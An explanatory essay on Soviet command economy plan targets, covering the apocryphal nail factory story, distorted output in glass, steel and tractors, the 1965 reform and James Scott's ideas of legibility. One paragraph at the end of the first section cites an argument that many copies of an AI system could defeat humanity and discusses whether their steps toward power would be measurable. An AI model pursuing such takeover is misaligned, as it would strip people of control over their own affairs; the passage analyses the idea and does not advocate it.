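# Measurable targets and the success of priority projects under command

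## Command economies, plan targets and the claim about measurable goals

In a command economy, superiors tell factories and farms what to produce and allocate their inputs, instead of leaving both to prices and buyers. The Soviet Union ran one from the end of the 1920s until its last years. It built nuclear weapons, tanks and rockets, some as good as anything in the West, while its citizens wore shoes that fell apart within weeks. One explanation for this contrast is that command works where a distant authority can count and check the result, and fails where success depends on quality, variety and fit to the user.

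Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman (1962), in *The Product Mix*, a chapter of a long study of Soviet industrial growth, retell a story from the Second World War that captures the contrast. An ambassador from a Western country was out with his military attaché when enemy planes attacked, and the two men stopped to watch a Soviet battery firing back. Young women worked the guns and kept up a rapid rate of fire, and the attaché, an artillery officer himself, was fascinated by the guns and by how well the crew handled them. After the raid he took out his pipe and broke a dozen matches before one lit. How, he asked, could people who made guns like that make matches like this? (Nutter had the story from another professor, so it is an illustration and not much more.)

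There is firmer evidence for both halves of the claim. Harrison and Markevich, in *Hierarchies and Markets*, a study of the defence industry under Stalin, put Soviet output per head in the late 1920s at about a quarter of the British level and a fifth of the American. Yet the Soviet Union built more than 4,000 aircraft a year in the decade before the war and nearly 30,000 a year during it, and its arms factories outproduced Germany's. For consumer goods, Nutter and colleagues cite a Soviet commission of the late 1920s which found that galoshes lasted half as long as in 1913 and that boxes of matches were 15 percent short in count. They judge that, over the longer run, quality rose quickly in metallurgy, machinery and munitions, and slowly or not at all in consumer goods, construction materials and chemicals.

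The distinction is not sharp. Tractors are machinery, yet inspectors rejected 28 percent of the DT-54 tractors from the Stalingrad plant in the first nine months of 1956. "Success" here means only that the leadership got what it had ordered, regardless of what everyone else had to give up.

### How a target reached the factory

Markevich and Gregory (2003), in *Soviet Planning Archives*, examined the once-secret files of the 1930s and found that planning was much messier than the popular picture, in which Stalin's planners wrote one great plan and the factories carried it out.

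The Politburo, the small group of party leaders around Stalin, set only the investment budget and very broad figures, such as the gross output of heavy industry, grain collections and freight. Gosplan, the state planning commission, which had about seven hundred specialists in the mid-1930s, did most of the work of turning those totals into figures for each ministry. Each ministry's planning department, with 50 to 100 staff, divided the ministry's figures among chief administrations (*glavki*), each of which ran a branch such as metals or wool. Each glavk then divided its share among factories.

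Everyone bargained over targets at every step. Factories cited broken furnaces and overdue repairs to get out of tasks, and the glavk either moved the task to another plant or refused. In August 1937 the metals administration told one plant to postpone a furnace repair and also increase its output of sheet iron. The ministry added up the negotiated figures and sent them to Gosplan and the government for approval. The "final" targets then went back down through the same levels.

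Final plan targets often came late. The big steelworks at Kuznetsk received its target for metal spikes three weeks after the quarter had begun. Any superior body could also change a final target at any time. In the middle of one quarter of 1937, the metals administration raised another factory's plan by 30 percent. Stalin openly defended such changes, writing that only bureaucrats could think that planning ended with the making of a plan.

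In these files, a full factory plan had many parts, including costs, profits and productivity, but in practice a factory answered only for its output and its assortment, meaning the mix of sizes, types and grades that users need. Officials filled in the rest afterwards to satisfy the reporting rules. Superiors approved the figures for pig iron, crude steel, ore and coke first. They approved those for rolled steel much later, partly because the supply departments first had to work out who needed which special steels. Tonnage is a better measure for pig iron, which is nearly uniform, than for rolled steel, which comes in hundreds of varieties.

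### Bonuses, and buyers with nowhere else to go

The plan had the force of law, and wilful violation was a crime, though few cases reached the courts. Day to day, financial incentives did more than prosecution to enforce the plan. A success indicator is the number by which superiors judge and reward a factory or an official. The term appears in the title of Nove (1958), *The problem of "success indicators" in Soviet industry*. Under the usual rules, a manager earned a bonus for reaching 100 percent of the target but not for reaching 99 percent.

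That gives the manager a reason to argue for a low target. Weitzman, in *The New Soviet Incentive Model*, analysed a later reform that tried to remove this incentive by tying the bonus to the ambition of the target as well as to its fulfilment. Suppose, for example, that the manager proposes the target and receives 2 rubles for every ton in it, plus 1 ruble for every ton above it, but loses 3 rubles for every ton short. A manager who expects to make 100 tons and says so earns 200 rubles. Promising 80 earns 160 plus 20, or 180, and promising 120 earns 240 minus 60, also 180. The honest forecast therefore earns the most, at least if next year's target does not start from this year's output. But the scheme only encourages an honest forecast of the indicator, so if the indicator is tons, the manager has no more reason than before to make steel that doesn't crack.

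A Soviet factory that received cracked steel usually could not switch to another supplier, as a buyer in a market would. As Harrison and Markevich describe the system, deals between enterprises needed authorisation from above, and an unauthorised one could count as corruption. Many products were made by only a few plants, and often just one made the exact item. Because almost everything was scarce, sellers could find a buyer for almost anything. Buyers had some protection from the state arbitration courts, which tended to side with them, and managers bribed suppliers or used illegal markets when they had to. Still, sellers had the upper hand and could quietly lower quality, which amounts to raising the price. The armed forces were the main exception, because they were nearly the only customer for weapons and kept their own officers in the factories. For most other goods, the authorities had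 to rely on the figures that factories reported, because buyers could rarely refuse bad products.

### Who can know what

The political scientist James Scott calls things *legible* when they are arranged so that a distant authority can count, compare and direct them. Unlike a field where people park as they please, a car park with numbered bays is legible, because someone across town can tell from a screen how full it is.

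A fact is *observable* if the parties can see it, and *verifiable* if one of them can also prove it to a third party. A barber and a customer can both see that a haircut is bad, but the customer would struggle to prove it to a judge. If the barber charged the customer's card twice, the customer could prove it with a bank statement. *Local knowledge* is knowledge of particular places, people and circumstances that is hard to put into a report, such as a baker's sense of which corner of the oven runs hot.

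### Three ways for an order to fail

People often run together three quite different difficulties under the heading of "planning failed".

The centre may not know what people want, or what would serve them best. The classic statement of this knowledge problem is *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, by the economist Hayek (1945). He argued that much useful knowledge is not scientific but concerns the circumstances of a particular time and place, such as a machine standing idle or a ship about to sail half empty. Nearly everyone has some knowledge of this kind that nobody else has, and it does little good unless that person has a say in the decision. Hayek thought people could not send all this knowledge to a central board, because turning it into statistics means lumping together items that differ in location, quality and other particulars, and the decision may depend on those differences. Circumstances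 also keep changing. He would therefore leave decisions to the person on the spot, who can rely on prices for information about conditions elsewhere. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economise on it without needing to know why.

Even if every manager were honest, the planning board would still lack the information it needs. Supply officials trying to work out the demand for special steels were in roughly this position. The argument is much weaker where the leadership is itself the customer, as the Politburo was for the atomic bomb, because the leadership already knows what it wants.

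A second possibility is that the centre knows what it wants but cannot check whether it has got it. Harrison and Markevich compare Stalin's economy to an army, in which results depend on the quality of both orders and compliance. Soldiers obey with minimal effort when no one is watching, and Soviet managers worked hard to appear compliant. The leadership responded with layers of auditors and police, and with threats. A decree of July 1940 made producing defective goods a crime equivalent to "wrecking", punishable by five to eight years in prison. But such a punishment works only if someone reliably finds and reports the defects, and complaints about quality still filled the newspapers in the 1950s.

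Lastly, the centre may know what it wants and see that it is not getting it, but lack the means to fix the problem. In January 1957 *Pravda* printed a letter from a shoemaker who named factories whose shoes needed repair two or three weeks after purchase. The next month three officials of a shoe factory replied, admitting that the quality was poor and blaming their raw materials, as Nutter and colleagues note. The officials had an incentive to blame their materials, but if they were right, better measurement would have recorded the defects more precisely without improving the shoes.

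A measurable target mainly helps with the second difficulty. It helps with the first only when somebody already knows what to ask for, and it hardly helps with the third.

### How strong is the claim?

"Command works for measurable goals" could mean at least three things, and different evidence would count against each.

- Measurable targets are *necessary* for success under command. One clear success at something that superiors had no good way of checking would refute this.
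- They are *sufficient*. Here a single failure is enough, provided that the target was easy to measure and captured what the leadership wanted.
- They are merely *helpful*. No single case can settle this one. It takes comparisons between projects that had similar resources and differed in how easily someone could check the result.

The attaché's matches count against the second version of the claim. Few products are easier to test, since an inspector could strike a hundred from each batch and count how many light. The commission of the late 1920s did count the matches in the boxes, and found too few. A defender can reply that success depends on whether a superior actually measures the result and acts on it, not just on whether somebody could. That seems right, but if "measurable" includes the leadership caring enough to look, the claim overlaps with much of its main rival. The guns pose the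 opposite problem, because a clerk in Moscow could not judge a gun's quality by counting, so someone first had to make that quality checkable.

Coal is an awkward case too. It had fairly high priority and a simple tonnage target, and a laboratory can measure its heat content fairly easily. Yet the heat content of an average ton fell by about a tenth between 1928 and 1955, by Nutter and colleagues' index. Much of the fall came from a shift towards lignite, a cheap low-grade coal. The planners may have thought this trade worth making, in which case the fall was not a failure of command, but we can't tell from the tonnage figures alone.

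The main rival explanation is priority, since guns got the best materials, people and attention, and matches got what was left. The economist Alec Nove, who had seen a door handle come off in a Soviet hotel, warned against judging Soviet locomotives by it, because "door handles have no priority". A second explanation is a single agreed aim. People who all know they are building one bomb have less to argue about than an industry that must make shoes for millions of different feet. A third is known technology. Soviet engineers often had a Western prototype to copy, so they knew that the thing could work and roughly how. The famous successes tend to have had several of these advantages as well as measurable goals, so listing more successes will not show which advantage was responsible.

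The question has recently come up about AI, because a developer can run many copies of one system at once. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, has argued that such a population could be large enough to defeat humanity. If a few copies, or a person, commanded all the others, the group might have the strengths and limits of a command economy. It would then matter a good deal whether the steps towards power are easy to measure, like pig iron output, or hard to measure, like the quality of shoes.

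## The nail factory story and the documented record of distorted output

Many people know about Soviet plan targets from one story about a nail factory. When planners set the factory's target by number of nails, it made only tiny ones, and when they switched the target to weight, it made only huge ones. The story illustrates the problem well, but the evidence for it is thin, and the better-documented cases are less clear-cut.

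### Where the story comes from

The earliest known version seems to be a cartoon in *Krokodil*, the leading Soviet satirical magazine, in which one gigantic nail hangs from a crane. A worker asks who needs a nail like that, and the boss replies that this doesn't matter because the factory has fulfilled its whole nail plan at once. Several accounts place the cartoon in a 1954 issue, though some date it to about 1960. *Must strike with laughter* (Chervyakov, 2023) describes *Krokodil* as an essential part of the propaganda machine, so its editors were unlikely to be exposing a secret. The cartoon is decent evidence that officials knew about the problem and were happy to see managers mocked for it, but it is no evidence that the factory existed. People have since embellished the story. In one memoir the manager receives the Order of Lenin, though the cartoon's caption mentions no medal.

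The cartoon tells only half of the story, because nobody in it changes the target. The full version was in print by April 1956, when Alec Nove told it in a bank's economic review. Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman (1962) reprint the passage in *The Data*. In Nove's telling, the factory made only small nails when its plan was set by number and only large ones when it was set by weight. If the plan were set in money, it would make only the nails that were cheapest to produce, probably all of one size. Nove gave no place or date, and Nutter and colleagues were already calling the example "classic, if apocryphal".

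In 1957 *Newsweek* placed the factory in Kuibyshev, on the Volga. In its account, the manager beat a quota for the number of nails by making only small ones. When a construction trust reported a shortage of large nails, the authorities switched the quota to weight, and he made only large ones. He never made medium nails because neither quota gave him a reason to. This is the only early version that reads like a report of a real event. But it doesn't name the factory, date the events or cite a source, and the plot is close enough to Nove's that the magazine may just have repeated a story already in circulation.

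Later versions are weaker still as evidence. Time's *Russia* (1964) presents the factory as a hypothetical, and adds that a quota in rubles would give the country its first "Solid Gold Nail Factory". Curated SQL's *Goodhart's Law and KPIs*, a recent blog post, passes on a version that takes place in 1974, eighteen years after Nove's, and has the planners start with tons and move to numbers. (Goodhart's law is the rule that a measure tends to stop tracking the goal once people gain by raising it.)

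The giant nail is a joke, and the story of the Kuibyshev factory rests on an unsupported magazine report. Nobody has shown that any real factory switched from making only small nails to making only large ones, though something similar may well have happened somewhere.

### One factory, three targets

The story's logic holds whether or not the factory existed. Suppose a nail factory has 1,000 machine-hours a month and all the wire it can use. In one machine-hour it can make 30,000 small nails weighing 1 gram each, 15,000 medium nails of 5 grams, or 5,000 large nails of 30 grams. The official price per thousand is 1 ruble for small nails, 3 for medium and 8 for large. Customers need 6 million small nails, 6 million medium and 2 million large, which would take exactly 1,000 machine-hours to make.

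| What the factory makes in a month | Number of nails | Weight | Value at official prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only small nails | 30 million | 30 tons | 30,000 rubles |
| Only medium nails | 15 million | 75 tons | 45,000 rubles |
| Only large nails | 5 million | 150 tons | 40,000 rubles |
| The mix that customers need | 14 million | 96 tons | 40,000 rubles |

If the ministry counts nails, the manager does best by making only small ones. This produces more than twice as many nails as the useful mix of sizes, but leaves carpenters with none for heavy beams.

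If the ministry measures output by weight, the manager makes only large nails, because a ton of large nails takes less than 7 machine-hours and a ton of small nails takes more than 33. Carpenters then have more large nails than they can use, while people making furniture or crates don't have enough small ones. The factory also uses 54 tons more steel than it would need to make a useful mix of sizes.

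With a target in rubles, the manager makes only medium nails, and customers who need small or large nails get none. This result depends on the price list. If the price office raised the price of large nails from 8 rubles to 10, a month of large nails would be worth 50,000 rubles and the manager would switch to those. Nove thought a ruble target would lead to the nails that were cheapest to make, while Time imagined gold ones. In both cases the manager picks whatever has the highest official price for the effort it takes, and gold greatly raises the price of a nail while adding very little work.

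A manager would be tempted to favor large nails even if the target were modest. The useful mix would meet a target of 96 tons, but the manager could make 96 tons of large nails in 640 hours and keep 360 hours in reserve in case wire arrived late or the ministry raised the target mid-quarter. In practice, a manager would probably make some of every size to avoid complaints from customers and inspectors, but favor the sizes that counted most towards the target.

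### Steel, tractors and cloth

In July 1955 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, gave the party's Central Committee figures that fit this milder version. Nutter and colleagues quote him as saying that in 1954 the Ministry of Ferrous Metallurgy exceeded its overall plan for rolled metal by 173,000 tons but fell short by 155,000 tons on special steel sections, which were scarce, 85,000 tons on rolled wire and 25,000 tons on rolled wheels. Those shortfalls total 265,000 tons, so to finish 173,000 tons ahead overall, the mills must have made at least 438,000 tons more than planned of other products.

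Soviet mills rolled about 13 million tons of steel in 1940, and a good deal more by 1954, so the misplaced steel was at most a few percent of the total. This is a much smaller distortion than a factory making only one size of nail. It could still do plenty of harm, because a railway wagon is unusable if it lacks only its wheels.

Unlike the planners in the nail story, the Soviet authorities had set separate targets for these products, and somebody had measured the shortfalls to the nearest thousand tons. What seems to have gone wrong is that a ministry could miss those targets without much penalty as long as its total came out right. Counting a thing is not enough if nobody's bonus depends on the count. (Economists later built a formal model of how effort drains away from the unrewarded parts of a job.)

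Bulganin had similar complaints about three other ministries, all in heavy industry, the sector the leadership favoured. The Ministry of Machine Tools made more lathes and presses in total than its plan required, but too few of the heavy ones. The Ministry of Electrical Equipment beat its overall plan but fell well short on large motors, power transformers and turbine generators. The Ministry of Heavy Machine Building missed its plans for diesel engines and several other kinds of equipment.

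The Stalingrad tractor plant, by contrast, made the right model, the DT-54, but made it badly. Over nine months of 1956, receiving agents from the Ministry of Agriculture refused 28 percent of the plant's tractors and more than 15 percent of all the farm machinery they inspected. A *Pravda* editorial blamed machine shops at the plant for letting defective parts through to assembly. Pressure to produce a certain number of tractors may have caused the defects, but so may bad materials or bad workmanship. In the same editorial, a group of machine builders described spending 1,089 hours machining a grinder part that then had to be melted down because the casting had blisters.

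The 28 percent figure is embarrassing for the plant, but it exists only because agents were there to refuse the tractors, as military inspectors refused weapons. Without the agents, the plant would have shipped the bad tractors and counted them towards its plan.

Nove gathered cases that look more like the nail story. Soviet sheet steel was too thick and heavy because the mills had plans in tons, and accepting orders for thin sheet put a mill's plan at risk. Lorries made useless journeys to fulfil plans in ton-kilometres (the weight of a load multiplied by the distance it travels). Khrushchev complained in 1959 about chandeliers that were too heavy, because the plan was in tons, and sofas that were too big, because making big sofas was the easiest way for a furniture factory to fulfil a plan in rubles. Nove called such examples "semi-anecdotal", which seems about right, since they have named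 products and a clear mechanism but few numbers.

Time reported a stranger case at the Moscow Cable Factory, where employees cut the plant's use of copper by 260 tons. But the plant also had a quota for waste metal, which other factories used as a raw material. It now fell 590 tons short of that quota, and could have met it only by making scrap on purpose. The authorities fined the plant $102,000.

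Sometimes the authorities did count defects, but set the limits so high that the count hardly mattered. Nutter and colleagues detail the rules for textiles, which a Soviet trade journal explained in 1936. A bolt of cotton cloth, 35 to 40 metres long, was officially defective only if it had more than eight holes and seventeen stains. For woollen cloth the limits were 120 holes and 240 stains, so a bolt could have about three holes in every metre and still pass.

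Workers and managers could also lie about output. Factories paid most workers by the piece, and managers' bonuses depended on the output figure, so both gained from inflating it. Nutter and colleagues mention a clerk who weighed and recorded coal, and whose pay rose with the amount he recorded. They argue that false reporting was worst for low-priority goods and for goods that were hard to measure precisely, and that there was probably little of it in industries close to defence. This pattern fits the claim about measurable goals and the rival explanation from priority equally well. They also inferred it mostly from the incentives, since nobody outside the Soviet Union could audit the factories.

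### Why a new indicator moved the distortion

The glass industry is the closest thing to a real nail factory. The economist Gregory Grossman traced its history, and Nutter and colleagues quote his account. In the early 1930s the planners measured all glass in tons. This suited them, because they also measured the raw materials by weight, and could easily work out how much of each a factory needed. The factories responded with the thickest and heaviest glass they could make. That used up scarce alkali and added to an acute shortage of windows and tumblers. (The tonnage target wasn't the only cause, since factories were also struggling with new machinery for making continuous sheets.)

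In April 1934 the government switched to measuring window glass in square metres and glassware in pieces. Window glass then apparently got thinner and thinner. By the mid-1950s it averaged about 2 millimetres, and 30 to 35 percent of the flat glass that reached building sites arrived broken, partly because of careless handling.

A builder cares about a pane's area, its thickness and whether it survives the journey. Factories got credit for extra thickness under the old unit and for area under the new one, so they skimped on whatever no longer counted. Planners could also have set a minimum thickness, but someone would have had to check it, and a factory might still have saved money on the evenness of the glass or on the packing.

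Much of the quality of soap, unlike that of shoes, can be measured by one number, the percentage of fatty acid, which a chemist can test in an afternoon. Russian soap was about 85 percent fatty acid before the revolution, but factories replaced more and more of this with cheap fillers, and by 1930 the share was down to about 40 percent. Soviet statisticians therefore recorded output as an equivalent amount of 40 percent soap, so a factory couldn't raise the figure by adding filler.

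Nove thought that having planners specify every type of nail separately would be "a glaring case of bureaucratic over-centralization", and the reporting system was already close to breaking point. Before 1957 each factory regularly filled in more than a hundred forms. Even after that year's reforms, the centre collected current reports on more than 10,000 commodities, according to Nutter and colleagues. In 1953 only 3 or 4 percent of the people who did statistical work could use electric calculating machines. The head of the statistical office complained about a manager in one ministry who thought he couldn't run his factories without knowing how high their light bulbs hung. As the steel figures show, a more detailed plan would also have done little good if the total still mattered most.

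### Sales and profit after 1965

By the 1960s some Soviet economists thought that no physical unit would work as a target. Evsei Liberman, an economist in Kharkov, argued in *Pravda* in 1962 that the state should judge factories mainly by profitability. In 1964 two clothing factories tried a version of his ideas, making what shops ordered. Regional officials kept sending one of the factories orders of their own, and at one point threatened to punish its manager unless he cancelled his contracts with the shops.

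The government adopted a national reform the next year, under the new premier, Aleksei Kosygin. According to von Geldern's *The Responsive Economy*, factories now had targets for goods sold instead of goods produced, paid a small charge for their capital, and could reinvest their profits. The government also cut the number of compulsory indicators. Judging factories on both sales and profit was supposed to stop them from raising their profit rate by abandoning most of their customers, or raising their sales by ignoring costs.

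This should have made some difference. The factory with a ruble target in the earlier example made 15 million medium nails when its customers needed only 6 million. Under a sales target, it would have got no credit for unsold nails. But in a sellers' market, a builder who couldn't find large nails might well accept medium ones, or hoard them to trade.

Prices were a bigger obstacle. Leaving aside the cost of wire, the nail factory would have no financial reason to favor any size if a thousand nails sold for 1.5 rubles for small, 3 for medium and 9 for large, because each size would then earn 45 rubles per machine-hour. At 8 rubles, large nails would earn less than the other sizes. In a market, builders who were short of large nails would bid up the price until they were worth making. But Soviet managers could not set prices, so they could neither respond to a shortage nor profit from ending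 it. The price office would have had to find the right ratios for thousands of products and revise them whenever conditions changed, which is Hayek's knowledge problem again.

Targets in rubles also created a new way to cheat. A factory could bring out a slightly different model, get a higher official price for it, and report the difference as extra output. A declassified CIA paper describes this disguised inflation in the official output figures as particularly severe in machinery, where products are complicated and varied.

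The reform did not last. Hewett (1984), in *Soviet Central Planning*, puts much of the blame on the ministries that supervised the factories. The leadership had changed the indicators for factories but still judged each ministry by how much its factories produced, especially of major products, so the ministries had strong reason to keep interfering. Even without an official target for tonnage, a ministry could still fire managers, control their bonuses or withhold favours. By the early 1970s the ministries had regained their power over the factories, and the cut in compulsory indicators had been reversed.

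Hewett also faults the leaders for thinking they could change one part of the system and leave the rest alone, and for giving way when managers asked for exceptions. Further attempts in 1973 and 1979 did no better, and the economist Gertrude Schroeder called the process a "treadmill of reforms". These failures don't prove that sales and profit are bad indicators, because the Soviet Union never tried them with flexible prices and with ministries that had no tonnage targets of their own.

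### How far to trust the complaints

Much of this evidence comes from Soviet speeches and newspapers, and Nove warned in 1956 against drawing a general picture from such material. The authorities chose which failures to publicise. A burst of criticism might mean that an industry was unusually bad, that the leadership had decided to improve it, or that someone wanted to discredit the minister. Western firms had failures too, and mostly kept them out of the papers. Nove's main point was that anyone could compile a catalogue of Soviet absurdities and miss that the system as a whole worked.

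He also thought that much of the poor quality had little to do with planning itself. Factories full of half-trained former peasants would have spoiled a lot of work "under communism, fascism, feudalism or any other system". Skilled workers were scarce, and heavy industry got them first. A permanent sellers' market also contributed to the poor quality.

Nutter and colleagues accept most of this but find the warning a little too strong. Complaints tended to come in waves that covered many products at once, when industry was struggling to meet its quantity targets. One wave came around the end of 1956, when the new five-year plan was in trouble. They doubt that separate campaigns against particular industries can explain this pattern, and think factories under pressure really did let quality slip. Their argument is reasonable, though a leadership that was missing its targets might also have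 wanted more people to blame.

The direction of the error can help separate the causes. Untrained workers should make uneven or cracked glass whatever unit the plan uses. They have no reason to make it too thick when the plan is in tons and too thin when it is in square metres. The sellers' market explains why builders accepted the thin glass, but not why factories made it thin. The pattern is therefore good evidence that the indicator mattered, even allowing for the trouble with the new machines.

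The tractors are much weaker evidence. In the early 1930s a tractor station in Azerbaijan received 32 tractors from the same Stalingrad plant, and 30 of them had leaking radiators. An observer at the time blamed poor raw materials. Rushing to meet a target could cause such leaks, but one would also expect them from bad metal and inexperienced workers.

Bulganin's figures fall somewhere in between. Many of the products that the ministries neglected, such as heavy machine tools and turbine generators, were also difficult to make. A manager could have avoided them because he cared only about the total or because he lacked the equipment. Nutter and colleagues note that rolling mills may have been a weak spot in an otherwise modern Soviet steel industry, so the mills may have been unable to roll some of the missing 265,000 tons, regardless of the bonus.

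## James Scott on what a state can see and direct

In *Seeing Like a State*, Scott (1998), who spent much of his career studying peasants in Southeast Asia, argues that when rulers deal with things that, unlike nails or window glass, nobody has arranged for counting, such as an old forest or a peasant village, they rearrange them until they can count them. He argues that they often do great damage in the process.

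### From counting a forest to rebuilding it

Early modern rulers knew very little about the people they taxed. Many had no reliable list of who lived where, who held which field or how much it yielded. Villagers knew all this, but in a form that outsiders could hardly use. Scott's later essay *The Trouble with the View from Above*, published by Cato Unbound, gives the example of a road between two towns in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, which suits both. But several other nearby towns also have a Durham Road, so an ambulance driver needs the official name, Route 77.

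To tax or conscript people, officials record only the few things they care about. A land register might list one owner for each field and leave out the neighbours' right to graze animals there after the harvest. Courts and tax collectors then start to act on the register. The owner can now fence the field, and the village comes to resemble the register. If the grazing mattered, people are worse off in a way the register doesn't show.

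Scott's model for the whole process is scientific forestry, which officials in Prussia and Saxony developed between about 1765 and 1800. They feared a wood shortage and wanted to know how much a forest would yield each year. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent a line of assistants through a sample plot with boxes of nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They marked every tree with a nail, and the leftover nails showed how many trees of each size there were. Mathematicians worked out how much timber a standard tree contained, and foresters could then use tables to estimate the yield of a whole forest.

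Next, the foresters made the forest fit the tables. They cleared the underbrush and replaced the mixed woodland with a single species, often Norway spruce, planted all at once in straight rows. Local peasants lost grazing, food and medicines, none of which appeared in the tables. The plan was very successful at producing timber, though, for one full rotation, which could take eighty years. The second crop grew less well because the first spruces had been living off soil that the old forest had built up, and the foresters had cleared away the dead wood and undergrowth that would have renewed it. A forestry expert whom Scott quotes put the loss at 20 to 30 percent of production over two or three generations of pure spruce.

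This failure differs from the nail factory's. The foresters wanted timber, counted timber, and got it. But they left out something the timber depended on, and the effect took about a century to appear in the timber figures. Their method would still have met the needs of a king who wanted wood for one war.

Scott thinks plans for farms, cities and factories leave things out in much the same way. Any workplace depends on habits and improvisations that no rulebook covers, which is why workers can nearly halt production by following every rule to the letter.

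Scott doesn't conclude that states should stop planning. A government can't vaccinate people or pay them benefits without lists of who they are. In his view, a full-scale disaster requires a combination of four things: simplification by officials, an overconfident faith in the scientific design of society (which he calls "high modernism"), a state willing to impose the design by force, and a society too weak to resist.

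### Wheat and raspberries

Scott's chapter on Soviet collective farms ends with a short section, "The Limits of Authoritarian High Modernism", on when central direction is likely to work. Scott grants that it can be the best method for space exploration, transport networks, flood control and building aircraft. Controlling an epidemic also takes central experts who receive standard reports from hundreds of places. But he calls such methods "singularly maladroit" at putting a really good meal on the table or performing surgery.

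Scott explains the difference with two crops. Wheat needs little care between sowing and harvest. A combine can cut and thresh it in one operation, and the grain keeps for a long time and survives some rough treatment. Raspberries need a particular soil and yearly pruning. Pickers have to go over the bushes more than once, and machines are almost useless. The fruit lasts a few days at best, and spoils within hours if packed too tightly or allowed to get warm. A wheat farm can therefore run on a modest number of routines, while a raspberry grower must keep noticing things and reacting to them.

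The Soviet record fits this fairly well. Collective farms succeeded with the major grains and did badly with fruit, vegetables, eggs, dairy products and flowers. Most of those came from the tiny private plots that farm members were allowed to keep.

Even with wheat, command succeeded only in part, because it could produce large quantities but not cheaply. In December 1928 three American experts spent two weeks in a Chicago hotel room planning an enormous mechanised wheat farm for the Soviet government. The resulting farm, near Rostov-on-Don, sowed 375,000 acres. It grew a lot of wheat in its early years, but Scott calls it an abject failure economically. Across the country, yields per hectare of many crops hardly rose for half a century.

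Scott uses wheat and raspberries to distinguish work that a manual can cover from work that needs constant adjustment by someone on the spot. The explanation from measurable goals distinguishes results that a superior can check from results that he can't. The two distinctions often coincide, as they do for wheat, but they don't for raspberries. Growing raspberries is hard to supervise, yet a kilo of them is as easy to weigh as a kilo of wheat, and anyone can see mould. Similarly, a hospital can count how many of a surgeon's patients survive, although no manual can replace the surgeon's skill.

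Rockets pose the opposite problem for Scott. Designing a new one takes a lot of improvisation, unlike sowing wheat, but it is easy to check by radar whether the rocket reached orbit. His concession about space exploration therefore doesn't follow from his comparison of crops, and the only other reason he gives for it is the need for large, closely coordinated organisations.

In a later book, *Two Cheers for Anarchism*, Scott comes closer to a general rule. He finds central control impressive where the product has to be uniform and the work happens in a setting built for the purpose. His examples are Ford's Model T and a McDonald's restaurant, where the equipment is so standard that a supervisor can inspect everything with a clipboard. This would cover a factory making its thousandth identical aircraft, but not the team that designed the first one. Scott also admits that small producers can't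 build an airplane or send a man to the moon, but he adds that the big firms that can do so depend on combining thousands of smaller inventions that they didn't make and perhaps couldn't have.

Raspberries count against the idea that a measurable result is enough for command to work. A defender of this idea could reply that a sensible commander would demand the fruit and leave the method to the grower. The Soviet state did something like this with private plots. It required families to hand over quotas of milk, meat and eggs from the plots, but didn't tell them how to produce the food.

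The comparison between crops is confounded because families also kept or sold whatever was left after the quota, which gave them a reason to take care, while they worked on the collective fields for almost nothing. Grain also mattered far more to the leadership than soft fruit did, so priority may explain part of the difference. Growing wheat on private plots would have helped separate these causes, but the plots were too small to make it worthwhile.

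### Bad farms that served the state

The collective farms look different when judged by what the leadership wanted from them. Before 1917, landlords' estates and large peasant farms had produced nearly three-quarters of the grain that reached the market. The revolution broke up these holdings, and the smaller farmers who took over the land ate more of what they grew. They were also hard to tax, because village communes had long hidden land from officials. As a result, the 1917 census missed about 15 percent of the country's arable land.

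In 1918 armed bands went into the villages and took what they could find, which set off more than 150 uprisings. By 1921 the government had to back down and allow private trade. It went back to compulsion in 1928, when it demanded grain at a fifth of the market price. Each round of seizures met more resistance. In late 1929 Stalin decided to force all the peasants onto collective farms, and sent 25,000 party members from the towns to oversee it.

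The human cost was appalling. Estimates that Scott cites for deaths in the campaign and the famine that followed run from 3 or 4 million to more than 20 million. The country lost over half of its livestock. Nor did the farms become the modern, productive enterprises that Lenin had imagined. On the eve of the Second World War only one collective farm in twenty-five had electricity. Scott blames unfree labourers who did as little as they could, plans that took no account of local conditions, and officials who had no reason to listen to the people below them. (He also mentions bad weather, wartime conscription and the crank biology of Trofim Lysenko, so not all of the failure was due to central direction.)

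Yet Scott calls collectivization a qualified success at two older aims of government, taking produce and keeping control. The state took about 63 percent of the harvest in 1931 and exported 5.2 million tons of grain that year, while people in the countryside went hungry. It also abolished the village commune, through which peasants had organized land seizures and resisted grain collectors. The church, tavern, market and local mill disappeared as places where people could meet outside official control. An internal passport system kept the peasants from leaving.

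Scott finds the same preference in much milder regimes. In colonial Malaya, smallholders could undersell the big rubber estates, but British officials went on protecting the estates, partly because British investors owned them. But the government of independent Malaysia also built large and very expensive planned settlements to grow rubber and palm oil, when pioneers were already clearing land at almost no cost to the state. He thinks these schemes were attractive because an estate with one crop and a resident workforce is far easier to tax and police than thousands of scattered smallholders. If rulers will knowingly accept lower output in exchange for control, low output alone doesn't show that a scheme failed them.

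### Were seizure and control measurable?

Officials can make something legible without getting a good measure of what they want. From the 1790s until 1917, France taxed houses by the number of their doors and windows, as Scott recalls in the Cato Unbound essay. An assessor only had to walk around the outside and count. The number was supposed to indicate the size of the house, but peasants built and altered their homes to have as few openings as possible. The count remained accurate but became a worse guide to size. The government raised the rate to recover the revenue, and country people's health suffered for more than a century.

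Planners made a similar mistake on the collective farms. One farm received orders to double its area of hay, but the planners had included private plots and quicksand in the figure. An inspector could confirm the number of hectares even if the land produced no feed. A goal is usefully measurable only if the count goes up when the ruler gets more of what he wants, and this remains true after people start trying to raise the count.

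Grain deliveries come close to this. The leadership wanted control of the grain to feed the cities and to export, and an official could weigh it when it arrived. A farm could lie about its harvest, but deceiving the official who weighed the grain would be much harder, unless he was sharing in the proceeds.

But officials could not tell from the weight of grain delivered how much they could take without ruining the next harvest. They based the quotas on unreliable estimates of the crop, and a farm that met its quota could expect a higher one next time. The dead livestock included many of the animals that pulled the ploughs. As in the spruce forest, the target was easy to measure, and the officials met it by depleting something it depended on.

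Control is a harder case. A visiting official could check that the commune was gone, the church was shut and every household was on the register. He would probably have heard about an open revolt. He could not count how many people were loyal, were working as slowly as they dared, or would join a revolt, and the regime mostly managed without knowing. If "control" means only that no organised group can oppose the government, he could partly check it, although a quiet village might have been obedient or just waiting for a chance to revolt.

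Force clearly contributed a great deal to the success of seizure, so measurability may not be the main reason it went better than farming. Growing grain well takes thousands of people who care about the result all year, while seizing it only takes armed men at harvest time. Closing a market is also easier than running one.

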